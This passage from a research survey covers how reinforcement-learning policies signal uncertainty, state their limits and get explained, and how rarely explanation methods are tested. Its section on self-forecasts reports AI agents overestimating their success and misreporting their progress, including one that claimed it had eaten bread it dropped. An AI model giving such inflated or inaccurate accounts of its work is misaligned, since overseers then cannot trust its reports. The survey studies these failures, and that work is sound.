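An agent can also hand over to a person or a more capable program. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of asking as well as the accuracy of the alarm. Let *q* be the share of alarms on which the agent would go wrong by itself, *L* the points it would then lose and *c* the cost of asking. If the helper always chooses well, the agent should ask when

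*qL* > *c*

In the cell below the lava, a fatal step loses 95 points. If 16% of alarms flag a step that is really unfamiliar, and every such step is fatal, asking for help saves about 15 points per alarm on average. Asking is then worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 15 points. If only one in ten of those unfamiliar steps is fatal, asking saves about 1.5 points per alarm. A high rate of false alarms can therefore be acceptable when the penalty for asking is small compared with the loss from a mistake.

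Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, call this problem "learning to yield and request control" and built a benchmark for it, YRC-Bench, with simulated experts in several environments. They study a demanding setting in which the agent never interacts with the expert during training, then has to handle both a changed environment and the expert's interventions. The agent therefore can't learn by trial and error when asking helps, and has to rely on some signal of its own uncertainty.

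In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a separate policy learns when to alert the human supervisor of an exploring robot. It trains on records of how useful past interventions were and how well the robot was progressing by itself. Jiang and colleagues tested the approach in simulation with users of different skill levels, then ran a study with a physical robot. They report more efficient exploration and fewer unnecessary alerts, with better support for novices and no loss of performance for experts.

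This design avoids the problem with the sphere because it predicts whether help will be useful, not just whether the situation is new. But the alert policy is also learned. It was trained on only certain kinds of trouble, and it may be wrong about others for the same reasons as the policy it monitors.

### When the agent competently pursues the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new setting without any sign of difficulty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, where the policy acts incompetently in unfamiliar settings, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. A lava-grid agent that keeps bumping into the same wall is an example of capability misgeneralisation. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied is closer to goal misgeneralisation, since it sometimes navigated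 skilfully to the top right corner instead of to the cheese.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalised this failure and demonstrated it in games that generate a new level for every episode. These games were designed to teach agents skills that carry over to new levels, but slightly modified versions still produced the failure. The failure requires a proxy, which is something that coincides with the intended goal throughout training but not later. For the maze agent, the proxy was the corner, because the cheese was always near it in training.

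None of the three families of detectors is well suited to this case. Suppose the cheese is at the bottom left. Five value networks trained on the same mazes may all have learned to value the corner, in which case they would agree. A model of the environment would still predict the effect of every move correctly, because the walls and floors work as before. A distance score might rise because the cheese is in a new position, but it would rise in the same way for any new position, including ones where the agent goes straight to the cheese. A help policy triggered by lack of progress would not be triggered, because the agent moves steadily toward the corner. The missing reward would reveal the problem, but as Haider and colleagues point out in *Can you trust your Agent?*, the reward is usually unavailable once an agent is in use.

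The benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a detector would raise an alarm when a proxy no longer matches the goal. The faults they include mostly alter sensors, motors, physics or the objects that the agent handles. A changed goal involves none of these, so a high AUROC on such faults is no reason to expect an alarm in this case.

An explanation could help here if it correctly stated that the agent is drawn to the corner as well as the cheese, but researchers had to think of moving the cheese to get that explanation.

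The other option is to prevent the failure in training. More varied levels help, according to the 2021 paper, because the agent then has to tell the goal from the proxy. But a few levels where the two differ may not be enough. Suppose one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, and an agent that always heads for the corner loses 50 points there. Its average loss is 0.05 points per maze, so training that maximises the average return puts little pressure on the agent to change.

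*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different training objective. The regret of a policy on a level is the best return achievable there minus the return that the policy gets:

regret = *R*_best − *R*_policy

Training minimises the largest expected regret on any level instead of maximising the average return. In the example, that regret is the full 50 points, however rare the maze. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average can lead to goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the largest regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were less prone to it, although they did not always find a policy that met the objective. The protection covers only the levels that training can generate, so it does not help if the designer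 never allows the cheese to leave the corner.

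## Telling people where a policy can be relied on

A detector raises its alarm while the policy is running, but people usually have to decide beforehand whether to use a policy at all. For that they need a written statement of its limits. A useful one has at least four parts:

- the conditions in which someone tested the policy
- the success rate to expect in those conditions, with the number of runs behind it
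- the signs of trouble that an operator can watch for
- the range of situations in which someone compared the explanation with the policy

The number of runs matters because a small test can miss a serious fault. A policy that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). So 100 successes in a row show, with about 95% confidence, that the policy fails no more than 3% of the time, but only under conditions like those in the test.

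As an invented example, suppose a network crosses a lava grid with 44 floor cells, and the bridge can be in the upper, middle or lower row. The agent's position and the bridge's row give 132 possible states. An engineer trains a small decision tree to copy the network and publishes it with this statement:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions tested | 200 runs from random cells on the left, bridge in the upper or middle row |
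| Expected success | The network reached the goal in 194 runs (97%, with a 95% interval of 94 to 99%) |
| Signs of trouble | The agent bumps into the same wall twice or takes more than 20 steps |
| Agreement of tree and network | 98.5% of 2,400 steps in the network's runs and 96% of 2,600 steps in the tree's own; always guessing "right" would score 70% |
| States compared | 70 different states, all with the bridge in the upper or middle row |
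| States never compared | The other 18 states with those bridges, and all 44 with the bridge in the lower row |

Most published surrogates would need to add the last two rows. Runs revisit the same cells, so 5,000 comparisons cover barely half of the 132 possible states. On a grid this small, the engineer could compare the two policies in every state. When the states are screen images, nobody can list them all, so engineers would have to describe the gaps in coverage by features such as the level or the number of enemies.

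### Clips of weaknesses as well as strengths

One place to look for a policy's weak spots is the record of its own experience. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, extract telling moments from counts and value estimates that an agent can easily collect. These are the elements they tested:

- Frequent and rare situations are the states that the agent visited most and least often.
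- Certain and uncertain decisions are states where the agent nearly always took the same action, and states where its choices varied.
- Favourable and adverse situations are states that the agent values at least as highly as every state that can follow, or no more highly than any of them.
- Likely sequences are the most probable routes from an adverse state to a favourable one.

They measure uncertainty by how evenly the agent spread its choices:

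evenness = −Σ p(*a*) ln p(*a*) / ln *N*

where p(*a*) is the share of visits on which the agent took action *a*, and *N* is the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it used every action equally often. An agent with four actions that split its choices between two of them would score 0.5. As with action probabilities, a high score may only mean that two routes are equally good.

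Sequeira and Gervasio tried this with three agents that play Frogger. One played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious on the road and often ran out of moves. The third received such a large penalty for drowning that it never entered the river, so it couldn't reach the goal on the other side. The program made short clips around each type of moment, and 77 people watched them and judged whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table shows how far the viewers' comparison of the agents was from the truth, for eight of the eleven kinds of summary. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

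| Clips shown | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Certain decisions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Adverse situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Favourable and adverse | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One of every element | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Favourable clips alone were often good enough for ranking the agents, but they gave a poor idea of the overcautious one. On a separate measure, people's estimates of the level the overcautious agent could reach were off by 0.95 after favourable clips and by 0.48 after adverse ones. Adverse clips, however, made the good player look worse than it was. Summaries that mixed frequent and rare situations worked best overall. The type of summary made no significant difference to people's confidence in their answers, so their confidence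 was no guide to whether a summary had misled them.

No summary showed people what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river, and they thought it needed practice everywhere. The scoring made this result look worse than it was, because Sequeira and Gervasio counted the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice. This agent never died in the river, so anyone who correctly said it needed practice there would have lost marks.

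*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search for clips, whereas in these earlier studies the designer chose them. A user might use menus to ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. The program translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and finds matching clips in a library of recorded runs. People with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this tool than with a fixed summary, and they used it to test their own hypotheses.

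But an empty search result could mean either that the agent never changes lanes in that way or that the library contains no run in which it started behind another vehicle. The tool could distinguish these cases by showing how many recordings meet the starting condition. If none do, the user has found a gap in the testing.

### Rules that link conditions to behaviour

A written rule can state a limit more directly than a clip. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, extract such rules from an agent that has to reach a goal on an 8 by 8 grid, collect fuel on the way and escape a pursuer. Their method works as follows:

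1. Describe each state with 132 features, such as whether the agent is closer to the goal than the pursuer is.
2. Have an expert list milestones, such as reaching a fuel pod.
3. Label each step with the milestone that the agent reaches next, and treat that as its strategy at the time.
4. Train one small decision tree to predict the strategy from the features, and another to predict from the starting position whether the agent will succeed.

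One resulting rule is that the agent heads straight for the goal when the goal is nearer than the fuel pod closest to it. The second tree is almost a statement of the policy's limits because it lists starting conditions that lead to failure.

The agent also had a learned model of its environment, so Acharya and colleagues could repeat the procedure on imagined runs, in which the model predicts what happens after each action. They tested all the trees on the same real runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of a tree's accuracy on each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

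| Tree | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, from real runs | 86.9% | 65.9% |
| Success or failure, from imagined runs | 85.9% | 63.1% |
| Strategy, from real runs | 78.4% | 43.6% |
| Strategy, from imagined runs | 75.5% | 37.8% |

Always predicting the more common outcome would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the trees for success or failure are much less informative than their plain accuracy suggests. If 85% of runs succeed, a tree that recognised 96% of the successes but only 35% of the failures would have roughly the scores in the first row. Such a tree would state the policy's limits badly, because it would miss most of the failures that users need to know about.

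The imagined runs did nearly as well as the real ones, so they may help people find dangerous conditions before deployment. But the learned model was trained on this environment. If the real environment changes in a way that the training data didn't include, the imagined runs will leave the change out.

### Robots that report their own competence

Research on autonomous vehicles and robots has a name for an agent's assessment of its own ability to do a task: machine self-confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide it into five factors:

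- outcome assessment: how likely the agent is to achieve a result that the user would accept
- solver quality: whether its decision-making algorithm is good enough for the task
- model and data validity: whether its picture of the world fits the real one
- alignment with the user's intent
- past experience with similar tasks

They borrow the idea from engineers, who design a bridge with a margin of safety and widen the margin when they are less sure of the loads. So far they have worked out detailed calculations for only the first two factors. The other three are harder and include those that would cover a moved lava bridge or an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

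The first factor already produces reports that a person can read. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulates its task 100 times and compares the rewards with the lowest reward the user would accept. It converts the result to a number between −1 and 1, and then to a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." A number from −0.25 to 0.25 counts as "fair" confidence.

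The sentence is easy to understand, but it omits the acceptable reward, which the researchers fixed at 0, and the simulated conditions. If every simulated grid had its bridge in the same place, a robot could report good confidence and then drive into the lava. A report can also go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the agent compare its observations with its model's predictions during the task and produce a new report when they no longer match. They tested this on a simulated delivery task.

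Such reports seem to help people. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which robots' reports of their own capabilities improved both operators' decisions about when to rely on the robots and the team's performance. That benefit depends on the reports being accurate, which needs to be tested separately.

### Whether agents can forecast their own success

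A language-model agent can report its chances in words, so researchers can ask it directly and compare the answer with what happens. Forecasts are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies: of all the tasks to which an agent gives a 70% chance, it should complete 70%. A common measure sorts the forecasts into ten bands and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ *p*_b |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

ECE is the expected calibration error, *p*_b is the share of forecasts in band *b*, conf(*b*) is the average forecast in that band, and acc(*b*) is the share of those forecasts that came true. An agent that always forecasts 80% and succeeds half the time has an ECE of 0.30.

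An agent that succeeds on half its tasks and forecasts a 50% chance of success for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose which tasks to give it. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate the tasks the agent completes from the ones it fails.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated its success on programming tasks. In one experiment, they offered models a series of nine contracts. For each contract it accepted, a model earned a dollar if its program worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned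 from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. All the models chose fairly sensibly given their own forecasts, so they lost money mainly because those forecasts were too high.

Overconfidence was just as clear in longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 difficult software problems, then had a second copy of each model inspect the proposed solution and estimate the chance that it was correct.

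| Model | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

For all three models, forecasts made before the problem was attempted separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after seeing the finished work, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the problem is.

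More recent models are still overconfident on hard engineering work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long tasks, such as designing an aircraft, and scored the results on hidden test cases. After each run, the model read the log and forecast its score out of 100. All 14 forecast too high, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, but the ranges did so in only 55% of runs. Beam 1.0 had the smallest overestimate, 13 points, but it scored only 3.3 on average across the benchmark, so a small error in points isn't necessarily a sign of good self-knowledge.

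Physical tasks give similar results. Yang and colleagues had eight models carry out 100 household tasks in a simulator that sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop something. Late in a task, all eight overestimated their progress, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. After one model dropped some bread and its observation showed an empty hand, it reported that it had probably eaten the bread. Even after the task was over, calibration errors for the final result ranged from 0.09 to 0.35.

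It is hard to tell whether newer models forecast better. Barkan and colleagues saw steady improvement only among Claude models, with no trend for GPT or Llama. Kaddour and colleagues found overestimates of 34 to 55 points, compared with 21 points in *OWE-Bench*, but the two studies used different tasks and kinds of score. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1 Terra judged its progress more accurately than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurately than Claude Sonnet 5.5, so self-assessment doesn't always improve with a model's nominal tier.

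Newer agents also don't always err in the same direction. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed experiments and forecast whether a particular result would occur. GPT-6 Astra and three other models were overconfident, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident. The agents' forecasts were no more accurate than those of an outside model that had read only the plans and the paper on which the plans were based. The forecasts were more about experimental results than the agents' own abilities, but they give reason to doubt that an agent knows much more than an outsider about how its work will turn out.

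### Correcting the forecasts

If an agent is consistently overconfident, a simple formula can correct its forecasts. Yang and colleagues use

*q*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*q*) + *b*)

where *q* is the original forecast, logit(*q*) is its log odds, σ converts the result back to a probability, and *a* and *b* come from earlier tasks with known results. The correction reduced the calibration error for every model and every kind of report. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports on whether its last action had helped, the error fell to 0.0003. But this happened because all the corrected forecasts ended up in the same band. The originals had an AUROC of 0.53, so there was almost no information in them to preserve.

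Prompts can have the same weakness. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the inspecting models to look for bugs before giving a forecast, the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the prompt lowered its forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad solutions. A formula like the one above gave an error of only 0.01, though it didn't improve how well the forecasts separated good solutions from bad. For Gemini and Claude, there was weak evidence that the prompt lowered forecasts more for bad solutions, which would be more useful.

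Training can add some real information. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for good forecasts at each step of a text-based household task. The main part of the reward was

*r* = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the forecast and *Y* is 1 if the agent eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when *c* = *p*. The agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without any loss in task success.

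Most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks were too hard. The trained agent was much worse at telling whether a particular attempt was going well. Its forecasts would therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to assign than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt.

### What the law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations. High-risk systems include safety components used in managing road traffic. The instructions must give the accuracy that the provider found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The original text set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date until December 2027 at the latest.

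This covers the first two parts of a good statement fairly well but is weaker on explanations. The instructions must describe any technical features that help to explain the system's output, but the article doesn't specifically require the provider to say where anyone has checked an explanation against the system. A provider could describe a surrogate tree, leave out the layouts on which nobody had tested it, and still comply.

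### Whether stated limits are specific enough to use

A provider can also satisfy such a duty with a sentence like "performance may be lower in unfamiliar conditions," which is true of every policy and which an operator can't act on. *OWE-Bench* provides some evidence that general warnings change little. In about half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were too high by as much as the forecasts for the other runs.

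A provider can state a policy's limit as a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "With the bridge in the lower row, the agent reaches the goal in 40% of runs." Testers can then score it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. Suppose an agent meets two layouts equally often and succeeds in 95% of runs on one and 40% on the other. A provider who gives only the overall rate of 67.5% scores 0.219, while one who gives the correct rate for each layout scores 0.144. The difference measures how much the forecast improves when it distinguishes between the layouts.

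The test has to use new cases. In *OWE-Bench*, the models' work scored 18 points higher on the cases they had been able to see than on the hidden ones, and a provider's statement based on familiar cases would probably also be less accurate on new ones. The comparison with an overall rate matters too, because a forecast can sound precise without adding any information. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built forecasting models and gave the probability that each would beat a simple benchmark. When Anthropic's Opus concluded that its model would win, it gave an average probability of 59%, but the model won only 41% of the time. Knowing the exact probability, rather than just the yes-or-no conclusion, barely improved predictions.

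Testing can't measure how well a policy performs in conditions nobody has tried. But an operator can still act on an entry that reads "never tested with the bridge in the lower row" by keeping a person in control in that condition until someone has run the test.

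## How often explanation methods are checked, and why most are not

Many published explanations have never been tested. Several groups of researchers have audited the literature to find out how many, but they sampled it in different ways and counted different things, so their percentages are easy to misread.

### How many papers test accuracy

The audit most directly relevant to policies covers only saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the work introducing any of four types of saliency map for reinforcement learning. In 11 of these papers, they found 46 claims that used a map as evidence about an agent. All 46 were based on interpreting the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also included a hypothesis about what the policy had learned. One claim was that an agent in a racing game had recognised the time of day from the background colour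 and was preparing for a new race. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

Even that count overstates the testing, because for one of the three claims the researchers only made more saliency maps from further runs of the game. For the other two, they changed what the agent saw, for example by adding an object to test a hypothesis about memorisation. Such a test could have refuted the claim. The audit counts claims rather than papers, so a paper that makes many claims affects the result more. It covers nothing later than 2019.

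Audits of explainable AI in general find more testing, but they can't show how good the tests were. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers at 12 major conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported its method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, so they may have missed some tests. Some of the remaining two thirds may not have tested accuracy, because the audit covers 12 qualities of an explanation and would count a paper that measured only how short its explanations were.

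Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. That figure counts weak and strong tests equally, because the question was only whether a paper claimed to have run one. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96%.

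The large reviews don't show how many papers on explaining policies test the explanations' accuracy, and there seems to be no reliable figure. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, lists 189 studies and records the environment each one used, whether it included a user study and whether its code is public, but not whether anyone tested the explanation's accuracy. Most of the studies evaluated their methods without people, which could mean testing accuracy but could also mean measuring the size of a tree or the agent's score. Saulières classifies papers by what they explain and how, and neither category depends on testing.

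Nobody seems to have counted how many of them state the limits of the policy or of the explanation, either. The closest item in these audits is what Nauta and colleagues call "confidence", which covers whether an explanation gives the probability that the model's output or the explanation itself is right. That is useful for judging a single decision, but it doesn't give the conditions in which the policy works. Researchers could make the missing count from papers that Bekkemoen and Saulières have collected, by recording whether each one names any condition in which its explanation fails or hasn't been tested.

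### How many papers include people

User studies are easier to count. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the most striking figure. The table compares it with figures from the other reviews.

| Review | Papers counted | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | 49 on explaining reinforcement learning, chosen from 92 candidates | 24% |
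| Bekkemoen | 79 that build the explanation into the agent | 14% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce an explanation method | About 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | 0.7% |

Much of the difference between the last row and the others comes from how Suh and colleagues searched. They looked in Scopus, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI" or had a word such as "explainable" next to a term such as "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. They then kept only the 253 in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". They read these, set 16 aside as off topic and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people.

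The second list of words leaves out "study" and "participants". An abstract that reports "a user study with 100 participants" therefore doesn't match, although it describes what the team was looking for. The search also misses any study mentioned only in the body of the paper. Suh and colleagues treated all 18,001 papers that failed the filter as having no human evaluation. If one in twenty of those papers included a study, the overall figure would be 5.6%, eight times as high.

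Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at only 7%. That is fair, and all the audits agree that user studies are uncommon. But Suh and colleagues' figure is a minimum, not an estimate. Their search probably also picked up many papers that apply an existing method to new data, where a user study is less expected than in a paper that introduces a method. Reading a random sample of a few hundred excluded papers would have given a much better number.

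Many of the studies that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many evaluations only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025), which covers work from 2017 to 2025, reports that researchers rarely measured whether explanations improved people's decisions. A count of user studies therefore overstates how often anyone has shown that an explanation helps, and it provides almost no information about whether explanations are accurate.

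### Why researchers skip the checks

The most fundamental difficulty is that nobody can look up the true reason for a network's action, which makes it hard to prove that an explanation is accurate. But researchers can refute an explanation without knowing the right one, for example by randomising the network or moving the lava. They can also build cases where they largely know the answer, such as the Connect Four boards with hidden colours or the search-and-rescue agents that Zhang and colleagues programmed by hand. Checking a counterfactual state takes a single run of the policy. The missing ground truth therefore doesn't explain why 43 of the 46 claims about saliency maps had no further evidence.

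Fidelity scores also disagree with one another, so passing one test is only weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. This probably discourages people from testing. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 15 said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. However, the disagreement is a better reason to report several scores than to report none. It also lets researchers choose the score that favours their method, so some of the 56% of papers that claim to test faithfulness may have used only a favourable score.

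In 2022, Milani and colleagues criticized how widely the settings for evaluating explanations varied, from toy control problems to real healthcare data, and called for benchmarks with standard environments and measures. XRL-Bench has offered both since 2024, so the lack of a standard benchmark is now a weaker reason for not checking explanations. Researchers had already shared many environments before then. Of the 61 studies that Bekkemoen classes as intrinsically explainable, 15 used the same collection of Atari games. Agreed ways to score explanations were harder to find than shared environments.

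Some environments are difficult or impossible to edit. Atari games don't normally let an experimenter set the state directly, so Atrey and colleagues used a reimplementation. Several studies in Bekkemoen's list use hospital records, and nobody can rerun a patient's illness with one symptom changed. But many others use grid worlds, Cart Pole or similar small simulations, where changing the conditions takes a few lines of code. The two best-supported saliency claims came from researchers who edited the picture the agent received. The difficulty of editing medical environments and some robots' environments doesn't excuse the missing tests on small simulations.

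Cost better explains why user studies are rare. Nauta and colleagues list several other objections, including poor pay on the online platforms that supply participants and results that are hard to replicate. Participants may also prefer simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that match the network. These objections are reasonable, but they don't apply to tests that a program can run.

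Cost also doesn't fully explain how often researchers run user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from 2025 at a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference. About 19% and 20% of those papers, respectively, claimed a user study, compared with 11% at the three machine-learning conferences. The two extra samples are small, but the gap suggests that habits and expectations differ between research communities.

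Incentives to publish new methods may matter more. In the audit of 617 papers, 77% presented a new method as their main contribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to give more credit for defining a problem well or designing a good evaluation. But their 77% figure can't establish that reviewers are to blame, because it covers only accepted papers, and authors may submit little except new methods. A fairer test would compare acceptance rates for similar submissions with and without a serious check of accuracy.

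The survey also suggests that many people don't feel a need for such checks. Eight of the 34 respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Respondents most often evaluated an explanation by comparing it with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, while only ten cited rigorous research. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

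The respondents were few and mostly academics, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. But their answers fit what Atrey and colleagues found in the literature on policies, that researchers' expectations strongly influenced how they read heat maps. If authors and reviewers already find a map convincing, the authors have little to gain from an extra experiment that may undermine their claims. Of all the proposed reasons, this combination of convincing maps and weak incentives seems the most likely to explain why researchers skip even easy tests, although nobody has tested it directly.

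### Two checklists

At a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues argued that researchers have developed explanation methods in the wrong order, building them before agreeing what they are for or how to recognise a good one. They don't want to stop work on new methods, and their criticism is mainly of methods that are supposed to help users, not of research into how networks work. They propose five questions for any paper on explainability:

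1. Does it define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test whether the explanation is faithful to the model, in a way that suits its stated aim?
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
5. Have people tried the explanation in that setting, or is there at least a substitute test that researchers have validated?

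They accept that perhaps no single paper can meet all five, but they cite earlier work that meets each one. Asking the second question alone would have caught the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The checklist leaves out one important question, which is where the explanation stops being accurate. Engineers could answer yes to all five existing questions about a surrogate tree they had tested only with the lava bridge in the upper row.

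*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) presents a reporting card from the US Food and Drug Administration for explanation methods used with AI in medical imaging. One part of the card describes the method, its intended use, its assumptions and the cases in which it fails or misleads. The other part gives the method's scores for consistency under small changes to the input, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness for a task.

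Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three criteria with two heat-map methods and 150 synthetic breast X-rays, half of which contained a lesion. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the detector's accuracy stayed stable but the heat maps changed noticeably. A doctor could not have inferred this limit of the explanation from the detector's results.

For policies, the card should also record how long the test runs were, and whether the compared states came from the policy's runs or the surrogate's. Its plausibility score can be misleading, because Lago and colleagues calculate it by comparing the heat map with the known position of the lesion. If a detector relied on an irrelevant mark elsewhere in the picture, an accurate heat map would highlight that mark and get a low score.

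Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that useful theory might emerge from trying out many methods, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning always had a clear measure of progress, how well the networks predicted, while research on explanations has none. This seems too pessimistic for policies. Sandmann and colleagues used their account of Leela's late layers to make it solve more chess puzzles, and Taufeeque and colleagues used theirs to make a Sokoban agent solve a much larger level. Moshkovitz and colleagues largely exempt this kind of research, but both cases show that an explanation can produce a measurable result. The other objections are that existing methods may be too flawed to build on, and that quick experiments can help practitioners sooner than theory can. Neither is a reason to publish a method without testing it.

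### Explanations that don't claim to give the network's reasons

Some explanations can serve their purpose without describing how the network works. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that, for automated decisions about people, a counterfactual can be useful without revealing the system's inner workings. Someone refused a loan may want to know what would have changed the decision, and can use that information without knowing how the program represents income.

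This is a strong argument, and Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves use counterfactuals as an example of a well-defined explanation. But a counterfactual is still a claim about behaviour, and it can be false. For instance, many of the altered screens from GANterfactual-RL didn't lead the agent to take the intended action. A counterfactual can also be true but useless, such as that a loan applicant would have been approved if they were younger. And a correct counterfactual for one of a policy's moves doesn't show what the agent would do for the rest of the episode.

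Other explanations are meant for exploration, the role Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps. An engineer looking for a fault may find any good lead useful, and a later experiment can confirm or reject it. The engineers at NetEase found a bug this way. Suh and colleagues make a similar exception for science. If an explanation suggests a principle of physics or biology, experts can test the principle itself, and a user study is probably unnecessary.

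A teaching explanation may not need to describe the policy at all. "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" is good advice if it is true of the position, even if the program that chose the move has no concept of a fork. Moshkovitz and colleagues also concede that an explanation may not need to be faithful when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. In that case, the designer needs evidence that the explanation helps people rely on the right outputs more often.

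The table shows what explanations of these kinds may claim, and what it takes to justify each claim.

| Purpose | Example of a permissible claim | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Showing what would change an action | "With floor above it instead of lava, the agent would go up" | Run the policy on the altered state |
| Suggesting an idea | "The agent may be using the score to time its moves" | None yet, if the wording stays tentative |
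| Teaching a task | "This move forks the king and rook" | Check it against the rules and the position |
| Helping people decide when to rely on an agent | "People who saw this took over from the agent at better times" | Compare people's decisions with and without it |

None of these checks would justify saying "the agent went right because of the lava" or predicting how the agent will behave in an untried layout. Accuracy still matters for exploration, even though exploratory maps come with no guarantee of it. An engineer will waste time if a map often highlights the wrong things, and won't be led to test the real cause if the map never highlights it.
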